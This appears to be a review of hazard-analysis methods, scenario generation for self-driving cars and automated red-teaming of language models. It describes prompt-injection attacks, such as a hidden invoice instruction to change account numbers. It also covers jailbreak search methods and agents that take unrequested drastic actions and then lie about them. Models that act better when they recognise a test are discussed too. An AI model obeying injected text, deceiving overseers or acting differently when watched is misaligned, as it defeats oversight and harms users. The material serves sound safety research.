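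Incident reports are an imperfect standard. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, hospital reporting systems caught only about 6% of the harmful events that a review of patient records found. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) points out that voluntary aviation reports mostly describe events that people noticed and survived. A hazard list that matches past reports well may still miss the worst accidents.

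### Does more structure help?

Few experiments compare the methods directly. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016), 21 students used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis to analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners took longer with it. This is only mild evidence for STPA, because the participants were students and a longer list of requirements doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents.

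A document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a comparison of six hazard analysis methods for digital control systems. The Electric Power Research Institute sponsored the comparison, which found that no single method was sufficient. Engineers have since combined STPA with fault trees.

The antibiotic study suggests why a fixed checklist might help. Both teams mapped the same main steps, including giving the drug, so the missed doses fell within the part of the process they had described. FMEA teams simply list the ways a step can fail. By contrast, a HAZOP team would have applied the word "no" to each dose, and an STPA team would have considered the case where nobody gives a dose, so either would very probably have found the omission.

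A checklist can't make up for an omission from the description, though. Suppose a fraudster hides a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to change a supplier's account number. The team's diagram shows invoices as information that the agent reads. But a language model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction, in which case the fraudster is giving the agent commands. If the diagram doesn't show the invoice's sender as a controller, the team can examine every command in the diagram and still miss this one.

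Including a security researcher would probably solve the problem, because security researchers know this kind of attack well. But there are no experts to include on a connection that no one has discovered. Structured questions therefore seem most useful for finding overlooked failures in the parts of a system that people understand, and less useful when the system has an unknown ability or connection.

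### Hazard analysis for frontier AI

Mylius argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, would benefit from STPA. Their published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months. They found defects, and knowing about these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is an impressive result for so little work, but the judgement that the incidents could have been prevented was made in hindsight.

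To try the method on frontier AI, Mylius analysed an existing plan for supervising an AI agent that a company can't fully trust. The diagram included developers, a human auditor and monitoring software as well as the model. Besides technical problems, Mylius identified potential organisational ones, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown and human reviewers whom the agent might influence. A team that tested only the model would probably miss these.

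This shows that STPA can produce plausible additions to a safety plan, but not that it beats brainstorming. The plan was a sketch that was never meant to be complete, and Mylius didn't have another group spend the same time on it without STPA. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have led to similar findings. Mylius also took the hazards from an existing threat model, which listed 18, and analyzed only one in detail. The analysis could therefore reveal new ways for a known kind of harm to occur, but was unlikely to reveal a new kind of harm.

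Mylius proposes a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, then compare their results with the company's current list and record the time they spent. The results would be much better evidence, especially if a second group spent the same time on unstructured discussion.

### Language models as analysts

Working through every command or flow is tedious, so engineers have started giving the job to language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at following an STPA checklist. They do worse when they work alone. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to consider the system as a whole and did not follow up on their own earlier answers.

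Tetteh and colleagues deal with part of this by using software that creates, for each command, an empty entry for each of the four ways it could be unsafe. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. Models from five companies produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The software guarantees that no entry is blank, but the model also draws the control structure, so any command it leaves out gets no entries.

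In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o, the same diagram of an industrial plant. All four wrote worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense. Similarity scores are therefore a poor measure of how many real hazards a model has found.

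Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, measured what language models can add to experts' existing work. Earlier studies had applied FMEA to radiotherapy planning software, and the larger of them listed 290 possible failures. Staff who knew the software then used four language models to look for more. The models produced 190 suggestions, of which the team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 new possible failures.

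Only three of the 79 suggestions had a risk priority number above 125, the team's threshold for high risk. All three were about unclear responsibility, such as staff skipping a check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it. Two groups of hospital users in South Africa considered these plausible, although they already had safeguards against them. The models' own scores were little help in finding the important suggestions, since they averaged 110 and the experts' averaged 36.

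Finding three serious risks among 190 suggestions is a reasonable result after two expert studies, if reviewing the rest doesn't take too long. Some of the rejected suggestions may also be useful. For example, the team rejected "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as not meaningful, though it could easily contribute to an accident. One of the three high-risk failures closely resembled an earlier entry about staff omitting a check, but counted as new because it had a different cause.

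Newer models still have trouble judging how much a hazard matters. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from the car industry and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. Each case involved a car that accelerates unexpectedly, and the models had to describe what could happen and rate the risk. They nearly always identified who was in danger but often left out important details, such as a downhill road. The best score for risk ratings was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare and common ratings equal weight. A few simple rules based on speed and road type scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

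Asking the models to write out their reasoning led them to rate 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety measures as not needing any, a dangerous error they made in 14.9% of those cases without written reasoning. Wu and colleagues told the models what the malfunction was, so these results show how well models assess a known hazard, not whether they can discover one.

None of these tests reliably measures what share of expert-listed hazards a model would find by itself. The antibiotic study also suggests that one team's list would be a poor standard, because another team of experts would have missed most of it.

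A model's list may also affect what people look for. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI's analysis tend to think in its categories, spend their time checking its entries and doubt any hazard it didn't mention. Siddique estimates, without having measured it, that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort. The theory needs testing on real hazard analyses, but it fits a field experiment Siddique cites, in which AI assistance lowered consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

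AI help could make a list of hazards less complete. Suppose engineers working alone would find 60% of the hazards, and a model would find 40%. If they work separately and their discoveries are independent, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76%. But if reading the model's list first halves the share that the engineers find themselves, to 30%, the combined list covers 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%, slightly less than the engineers would have found alone. Siddique therefore recommends that people either work separately from the model and merge the lists afterwards, or finish their own analysis before asking the model what they have missed.

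## Scenario generation for automated driving

A self-driving car can cause an accident even when nothing in it has broken. Its camera may work as designed and still miss a grey lorry in fog, or its designers may never have decided what it should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. The international standard for such cases is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards caused by an incomplete specification or by sensors and software that perform too poorly. It excludes cyberattacks, and a separate standard covers broken parts.

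### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 divides driving situations into four areas, according to whether the car handles them safely and whether the developer knows about them. These are some possible examples:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for people on a crossing, and tests confirm it | The car brakes too late in heavy rain, and the engineers know it |
| Unknown | The car would give way to a carnival float, but nobody has checked | The car would mistake a mirror on the back of a lorry for open road, and nobody has thought of it |

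The developer's job is to shrink both unsafe areas. The standard's remedies for known problems include modifying the system, restricting its use and handing over control. The car that brakes poorly in the rain could get better sensors or stay off the road in bad weather.

Developers must first turn unknown unsafe situations into known ones, according to the simulation software company Ansys. They look for triggering conditions, circumstances such as low sun that expose a weakness. The British standards body BSI says this requires "appropriate coverage" of the environment in which the car will operate. Developers then estimate the risk from the situations they haven't discovered.

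It is hard to know what coverage is appropriate. A team could test every combination of weather and road type on its list and still miss the lorry with the mirror. Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the industry's safety standards concentrate on "specifically identified hazards", although a car without a human driver has to cope with an open world.

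### Driving ordinary miles

The simplest way to search is to drive on real roads and see what goes wrong. This doesn't require anyone to list the hazards beforehand, but it uncovers dangerous situations very slowly.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how slowly. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance that a car drives one mile without a death, and C is the level of confidence required, the car must drive

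n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. This is the exact form of the rule of three. For 95% confidence it gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour.

That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough.

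Strictly speaking, a major software update restarts the count, because the earlier miles tested different software. Even after 275 million miles, a developer would learn only the overall rate of deaths, not how many kinds of dangerous situation remained.

### A heavy tail of surprises

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that the number of kinds of unsafe surprise matters a great deal. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds, each occurs about once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times, and the developer could fix them all.

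But the same car could have 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal only 1% of them. If the developer fixed those, the average distance between surprises would rise from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning a large share of the risk comes from events that are individually very rare.

A real car probably has both common and rare hazards. Suppose ten common hazards each occur once in 10 million miles, and 20,000 rare ones each occur once in 10 billion miles. Together the common hazards cause one dangerous event per million miles and the rare ones cause two. After 100 million miles of testing, the developer has seen each common hazard about ten times and has seen about 200 of the rare ones. Fixing all of these reduces dangerous events from three per million miles to 1.98, a drop of only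 about a third.

A developer can look for signs of a heavy tail in its own records by counting the kinds of surprise that have occurred exactly once, as in the Good-Turing estimate. In Koopman's example with 100 kinds, almost certainly none would have occurred exactly once after a billion miles. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 995 kinds seen by then would have occurred once.

In 2018 Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide about the real world. By 2026, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman was more confident and thought companies had realised there were too many rare cases to catch. Some of these cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car trained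 on thousands of signs, poles and pedestrians may still get this wrong.

Koopman therefore thinks robotaxis will depend on remote human assistants for a long time. They could reduce the risk from hazards nobody has listed, but only if the car detects that it needs help, and a car that misreads the situation with high confidence won't request it.

### Sampling situations in simulation

Simulated miles are much cheaper than real ones. A developer can describe a situation, such as another car cutting in, and draw the speeds and distances at random from records of real traffic. If the records are good, the simulated crash rate should be close to the real one.

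Most of the computing still goes to simulating uneventful driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated about 234 million drives of 400 metres on a two-lane highway. The crash rate was 1.58 per 10 million drives, or about 37 crashes in total. Liu and Feng, two members of the same team, had already named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022).

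Koopman objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". This goes slightly too far, because ordinary movements can combine in ways nobody planned. But a simulator that leaves out lorries' mirrors will never produce a crash caused by a lorry's mirror, however many miles it runs. Searching for failures on real roads is slower but doesn't have this limitation.

### Adaptive stress testing

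A third approach steers the simulation towards failure. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the car's surroundings and looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a system that prevents mid-air collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

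Koren and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each step, a program chose how one or two pedestrians accelerated and how wrong the car's sensors were. The penalty for each choice grew as the behaviour became less normal. If the run ended without a collision, the program received a further penalty of 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The smallest total penalty therefore came from a collision in which everyone behaved as normally as possible.

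In one scenario, a pedestrian walked into the road at an ordinary pace and the car hit them because it ignored anyone who had not yet left the kerb. The search found a real weakness, but not an unanticipated one, since Koren and colleagues knew their driving model was unsafe and wanted to show that the method could exploit it.

The experiment compared two learning methods, a neural network and tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions. In the first scenario, the neural network needed 800,000 simulation steps and tree search needed 491 million. The difference was much smaller in the scenario with the careless car, where the neural network needed 800,000 steps and tree search needed 1.85 million. The tree-search figures are multiplied by 100 to allow for repeating the search until the result was reliable. The experiment didn't compare either method with random sampling, so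 it doesn't show how much time steering saves over an ordinary simulation.

Steering the search narrows the range of failures it finds. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran the method with two cars and two pedestrians and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped, because the program had found one easy way to produce a failure and kept using it.

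Corso and colleagues then rewarded the program for failures whose paths differed from those it had already found. With the same number of search iterations, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in four a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six one car followed another too closely. In a separate experiment, they counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal rules about safe driving, which excluded collisions where the car was not at fault. Both changes helped, but people had to decide what counted as different and who was to blame. A failure that was unusual in some way other than its paths would have earned no extra reward.

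### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues also train the surrounding traffic, but they want to estimate the crash rate accurately from as few tests as possible. Their program therefore minimises the variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change if they repeated the tests.

Most of the time, the simulated drivers behave like real ones. At selected moments, the program picks the most threatening nearby car and, with a learned probability, makes that car do something dangerous. Importance sampling then corrects for how much more likely the program has made each crash. On the two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 0.32% of these tests, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After the correction, the rates for the different types of crash agreed with those from ordinary simulated traffic, within the precision of the tests.

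The method is called dense because it removes uninformative moments from the training data. At almost every moment of a drive, nothing the other drivers do could cause a crash within the next second, so the program learns very little from those moments. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the program learned to cause crashes. The same program made no progress when it trained on all the data.

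This table shows how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
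| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. These tests showed the largest gains, but Feng and colleagues used simplified models of traffic for them. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests couldn't reveal a failure to detect them. The thousandfold saving in simulation is better evidence of what the method can do.

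The method can find crashes nobody scripted. In one, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake. This allowed another vehicle to change lanes from behind 2.8 seconds later and cause a crash. An engineer might not have thought of that sequence. But someone has to supply records of normal driving, a definition of a crash, a measure of which moments are critical, and a list of possible manoeuvres. Here the other vehicles could only accelerate, brake or change lanes, so any surprise had to be a new combination of those actions.

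Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They cite a model that describes a driving environment in six layers, and their tests mainly cover two of them, moving objects and the shape of the road. The others include weather, traffic rules and temporary changes, which would include roadworks. They suggest collecting data on more layers so that these can be added.

They also found that the program underestimated the crash rate when it trained only on drives it had steered, because a dangerous manoeuvre that it missed early on never appeared in its later data. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that tried a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

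### Newer ways to generate scenarios

Researchers are still working on the shortage of informative events. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learning programs can find a driverless car's failures. It uses a risk field, a measure of danger around the car, to give a learning system frequent feedback, not just feedback from rare crashes. This should make learning faster, but the designers must decide what counts as dangerous, so a hazard they leave out will not affect the feedback.

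A developer can ask a language model for strange things a car might meet on a freeway and have it write them as code for a simulator. It might suggest a loose horse, which no search could find in a simulator that contains only cars. Results from hazard analysis suggest that few of the ideas will be useful, since Nair and colleagues got three serious new risks out of 190 suggestions. Someone would also have to build a realistic simulated horse and decide how the car should respond to it. The model's suggestions can show that a failure is possible, but they don't come with the reliable frequencies needed to estimate a crash rate.

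### Waymo's closed freeways

The robotaxi company Waymo has a very good safety record on average. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo's mileage is nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the calculation also requires no deaths and no changes to the software.

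That June, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 had driven into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The software reportedly failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway service and turned to a software update, Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*.

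The problem recurred after the service resumed. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On November 11, California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the company's corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets.

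Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. One was for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed, and said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from this problem. The other was for intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

The November entries into the construction closure were not an unanticipated failure mode, because Waymo had recalled its cars for the same kind of failure five months earlier. Under ISO 21448, closed freeway lanes were a known unsafe situation by June at the latest. The November entries could still count as new under the rule Li and colleagues describe, in which a failure is new if the existing fixes would not stop it.

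The entries before June are harder to classify. According to Paoletto, Waymo's process for expanding its service includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, but that doesn't show whether it had tested closed freeway lanes. Its engineers may have missed the hazard, or they may have listed it and believed the software could handle it. They almost certainly knew about roadworks in general. Koopman's team had once found that an early perception system struggled to detect people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had left out rain and construction zones. At most, Waymo's engineers did not anticipate the particular way these cars failed. The same uncertainty applies to the car that tried to pass the highway patrol.

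After June, Waymo needed depth more than breadth. It knew which region to search, and could have run hundreds of tests varying the position of the cones, the signs, the lighting and the traffic in front of the car. If it did run such tests, they didn't prevent the November entries. The repair may also have been at fault. Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to remove a bad behaviour, and cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Restricting use, for example by keeping the cars off freeways, is a valuable remedy because it works even if nobody understands the fault.

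The 82% figure is consistent with all of this, because an average weights each hazard by the injuries it has caused so far, and closed lanes had caused none. Miles on city streets also improve the average without testing freeway closures. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18. If closed lanes later caused two more, Waymo would still have 80% fewer, so the average would barely change even though the hazard could kill a road worker.

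The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that driving into a closure is fairly safe. If one entry in 20 injured somebody, there would still be a 44% chance of no injuries in 16 entries.

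## Broad automated red-teaming of language models

Tests are easier to generate for a chatbot than for a driverless car, because a test can be a single sentence and another language model can write it. Since 2022, developers have used language models to run searches far larger than any team of people could manage. But most of these searches look for harms that someone has already named, so thousands of successful attacks can reveal very few unanticipated failures.

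### Generate, run, judge, repeat

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic method. One language model writes prompts, the target model replies, and a classifier flags the harmful replies. The tester then has the first model write more prompts like those that drew harmful replies, and repeats the process. The loop resembles coverage-guided fuzzing, which keeps inputs that reach new code, except that it keeps prompts whose replies the classifier flags.

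Perez and colleagues automated red-teaming partly because developers don't anticipate every failure. In 2016, for example, users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist and sexual messages. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but blamed a "critical oversight" for the incident. Perez and colleagues hoped automation would reduce the number of such oversights, though they didn't expect it to find them all.

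The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a large model from DeepMind. In the simplest version, Gopher continued a list of questions to ask someone, producing 500,000 different questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%). Only 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves, compared with 36% of those that human attackers had written for an earlier dataset. This suggests that people and models find somewhat different failures.

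They also searched for other harms, and found that the chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own and repeated private data from its training. These failures differ in kind from offensive language, but someone had to think of each one and supply a suitable prompt or judge.

To raise the success rate from 3.7%, they trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the judge found a reply offensive. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The generator had learned to ask what someone would do if they were invisible, which often led to an offensive reply.

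### Why rewarding success leads to repetition

Suppose a generator can write three kinds of prompt, which cause failures 40%, 30% and 1% of the time, each through a different weakness. If it uses them in proportions a, b and c, its average reward is

0.4a + 0.3b + 0.01c.

This is highest when a = 1, so training pushes the generator towards the 40% prompts. The generator then causes about 400 failures in 1,000 tests, all through one weakness. An even split causes only about 237 failures but has a 96% chance of revealing all three weaknesses. Adaptive stress testing had the same problem with its pedestrian and the stationary car.

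Perez and colleagues limited the repetition by penalising the generator for writing text that it would have been unlikely to write before it was trained to attack. With a weak penalty, the generator kept writing questions about invisibility. With a stronger one, its questions were about as varied as the human attackers' and about as likely to succeed.

Another remedy is to reward novelty directly. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* gives the generator extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. The results depend on how the software measures difference, and generators learn to exploit the measure. For example, they can make an old attack look new by padding it with irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) cites other work in which attackers tended to exploit diversity rewards.

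A generator can also find and exploit new weaknesses in the judge rather than the target. In an example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the generator asked how to tell whether a cat was a good friend. The target politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans, and the judge gave that reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic.

### Filling a grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds variety into the search by sorting prompts into a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

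In one update, the search might pick a prompt at random from the grid and get one from the cell for criminal planning through role play. It then chooses a destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly, and settles on fraud through misspellings. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first changing the subject to fraud and then adding misspellings. The search discards the result if it is too similar to the original.

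Otherwise the target replies to the new prompt. A judge compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the fraud-and-misspellings cell, then compares them again in the opposite order, since models can favour whichever comes first. If the judge finds the new reply more unsafe in most of the comparisons, the new prompt replaces the old one in the cell.

After 2,000 updates, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked against two small Llama models, and 98% worked against two others. The search did worse when it changed prompts only within their own cells instead of moving them between cells, and when it wrote each prompt from scratch.

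A full grid guarantees variety only across the twenty labels that people chose. The railway's double refund has no obvious place among categories such as violence and self-harm. The search can also throw away discoveries within a listed category. For example, it discards a new fraud prompt that gets a milder reply than the current one, even if the new prompt exposes a different weakness.

Rainbow Teaming can mislabel a prompt that does something unexpected. It adapts an older algorithm called MAP-Elites, which *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes step by step. MAP-Elites changes a solution and then assigns the result to a cell, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first. This avoids errors in sorting the prompts, but each prompt keeps its intended label whatever it actually does.

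### Separating goals from attacks

Language models can easily list varied goals for an attacker, but the attacks they write without further training seldom work. Reinforcement learning produces attacks that work but look alike. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) combines the two methods by generating the goals separately from the attacks.

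A language model writes hundreds of goals, each with a test of success. For example, if the goal is to make the target model urge its user to exercise, a judge checks whether the reply urges daily exercise. The attacker model then trains on all the goals. In the fuller version of the method, it makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward for an attempt that differs in style from its earlier ones. The total reward is the success score multiplied by the difference score, so an attempt that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets 0.09, while an attempt that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36.

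They tested several methods of getting GPT-4 Turbo to write unsafe content. The measure of variety compares the attacks' texts, and a higher number means the texts are less alike.

| Method | Variety | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with one example | 0.24 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 69% |
| Separate goals, single attempts | 0.11 | 89% |
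| Separate goals, repeated attempts | 0.15 | 86% |
| Separate goals, repeated attempts, reward for new style | 0.14 | 79% |

On this measure, separating the goals clearly helped. But Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity method's attacks still looked fairly uniform to a human reader, so the numbers probably overstate how varied the attacks were. Success also varied widely between training runs, especially with the curiosity reward.

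A bigger problem is that the table counts unsafe content of any kind as a success. When the judge counted only attacks that achieved their assigned goals, the success rate fell to 15% for single attempts and 3% for repeated ones. The attacker had mostly elicited whatever unsafe content was easiest to get, regardless of the goal, so a varied list of goals is poor evidence that the attacks found varied failures.

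The method worked better for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the target reads, such as a web page. The reward there depended entirely on the assigned goal, and between 32% and 42% of attacks achieved it. The goals were varied too, but in every success the target obeyed the attacker's instructions. If a failure counts as new only when it needs another fix, all of these successes might count as one failure, because a good defence against prompt injection could prevent them all.

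### Newer attackers

OpenAI has since moved to training attackers and targets together. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) rewards an attacker for causing failures and a group of target models for resisting while still completing their tasks. As the targets improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones. This discourages repetition without a measure of novelty, although the attacker could still concentrate on a few tactics at any one time.

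The attacker can also test a draft attack on the target, read the result and revise the draft. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising attacks this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, which supports searching in depth once a team has chosen a goal. The finished system found more working attacks than human red-teamers did in a set of prompt-injection scenarios, and it succeeded against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

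GPT-Red is good evidence that automation can find new methods of attack, but much weaker evidence that it can find new kinds of harm. One of its attacks disguised instructions as the target's own reasoning to extract private data. The method was ingenious and may have surprised GPT-Red's makers, but data theft was one of the goals they had given it.

Evaluations of other recent systems still mainly measure coverage of predefined lists. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests AI agents, and its first 500 successful attacks covered all nine of its risk categories and all twelve of its strategies. Of the 108 possible combinations of category and strategy, it reached more than 95 with attacks through the agent's internal state and more than 65 with attacks from outside. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by textual similarity instead of using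 a grid of predefined categories, but two prompts with very different wording can still expose the same weakness.

Researchers are also still studying repetition. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of attacks during training as well as their success rate.

### Petri and Bloom

Many failures of AI agents appear only in a fully developed scenario. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, builds these scenarios from seed instructions, which are short human-written descriptions of something to try. An auditor model acts out each seed by writing the target model's instructions, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the target uses. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and cooperation with misuse.

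A seed for the railway assistant might describe a passenger who gets a refund and then asks about something else. The auditor would invent the passenger's name, the journey and the payment system's replies. It might also happen to switch to Welsh and trigger the double refund. But because it invents the payment system's replies, it could not reveal a fault in the company's real payment software.

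Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Its developers draw ideas from real incidents, safety research and conversations with colleagues, and include situations that may matter only for future models. They test the seeds on several models and rewrite those that don't work. For the published comparison, two auditors each ran every seed once, giving 362 conversations per target. This design covers many situations but tests each one only twice, so a failure that a seed elicits in one conversation out of twenty would have only about a 10% chance of appearing.

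Petri can reveal more surprises than a grid of prompts, because the auditor improvises and the judge looks for many traits at once. For example, xAI's Grok 4 scored badly for deceiving users. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the model often took drastic actions nobody had asked for, then misrepresented them when questioned. Both traits were on the judge's list, but people discovered the link between them.

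*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a named behaviour instead of a situation. The first stage works out what the behaviour involves, the second writes scenarios that might bring it out, the third acts them out, and the fourth judges the results. If a team wants to know how often a model flatters deluded users, Bloom can write and run 100 relevant conversations.

It also has a diversity setting that trades breadth against depth. In a set of 50 tests, a diversity of 1 means 50 separate scenarios, while 0.2 means ten scenarios with four variations on each. Some scenarios brought out the behaviour almost every time and some almost never, so repeating them added little. Repetition was more informative for the scenarios in between, where small changes in the conversation could change the result.

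Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give models ten quirks, then tested Bloom on them. In nine cases, Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often. This was a real finding about an unaltered model, but Bloom tested for self-promotion because someone had specified that behavior.

The choice of generator affects what Bloom finds. When four models acted out the same scenarios, GPT-5 barely brought out one of the quirks, raising the altered model's score by about one point while the others raised it by about six. A team using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was almost absent. Using several generators seems an easy way to avoid this mistake.

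Petri and Bloom now work together. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0, released at the same time, lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom now writes seeds and a scoring guide from a description of a behaviour, and Petri runs them. Bloom has more than 20 built-in behaviours. A team can explore with Petri, then use Bloom to measure how common a problem is.

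### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so adding more tests helps little if they all look artificial. Suppose a model passes 1,000 scenarios without a failure, which by the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.3%. If it recognised 80% of the scenarios as tests and always behaved well in those for that reason, only the other 200 provide evidence, and the bound rises to 1.5%. If it recognised every scenario that offered a temptation as a test, the results set no bound on how it behaves when the temptation is real.

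To make Petri's scenarios more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the seeds with more concrete detail and had a separate model check the auditor's messages and send back any that seemed implausible. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced the rate at which models recognised a test by a median of 21.7%, the checks by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had recognised 30% of the tests would now recognise about 16%. The figures count only cases where the model put its suspicion into words, and nobody knows how often models recognise a test without mentioning it.

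Some clues that a scenario is a test are easy to remove, such as a user who behaves oddly or tools that contradict each other. Others are needed for the test. For example, to find out whether a model would misuse secret information, the auditor has to give it some, and being given secret information is itself suspicious.

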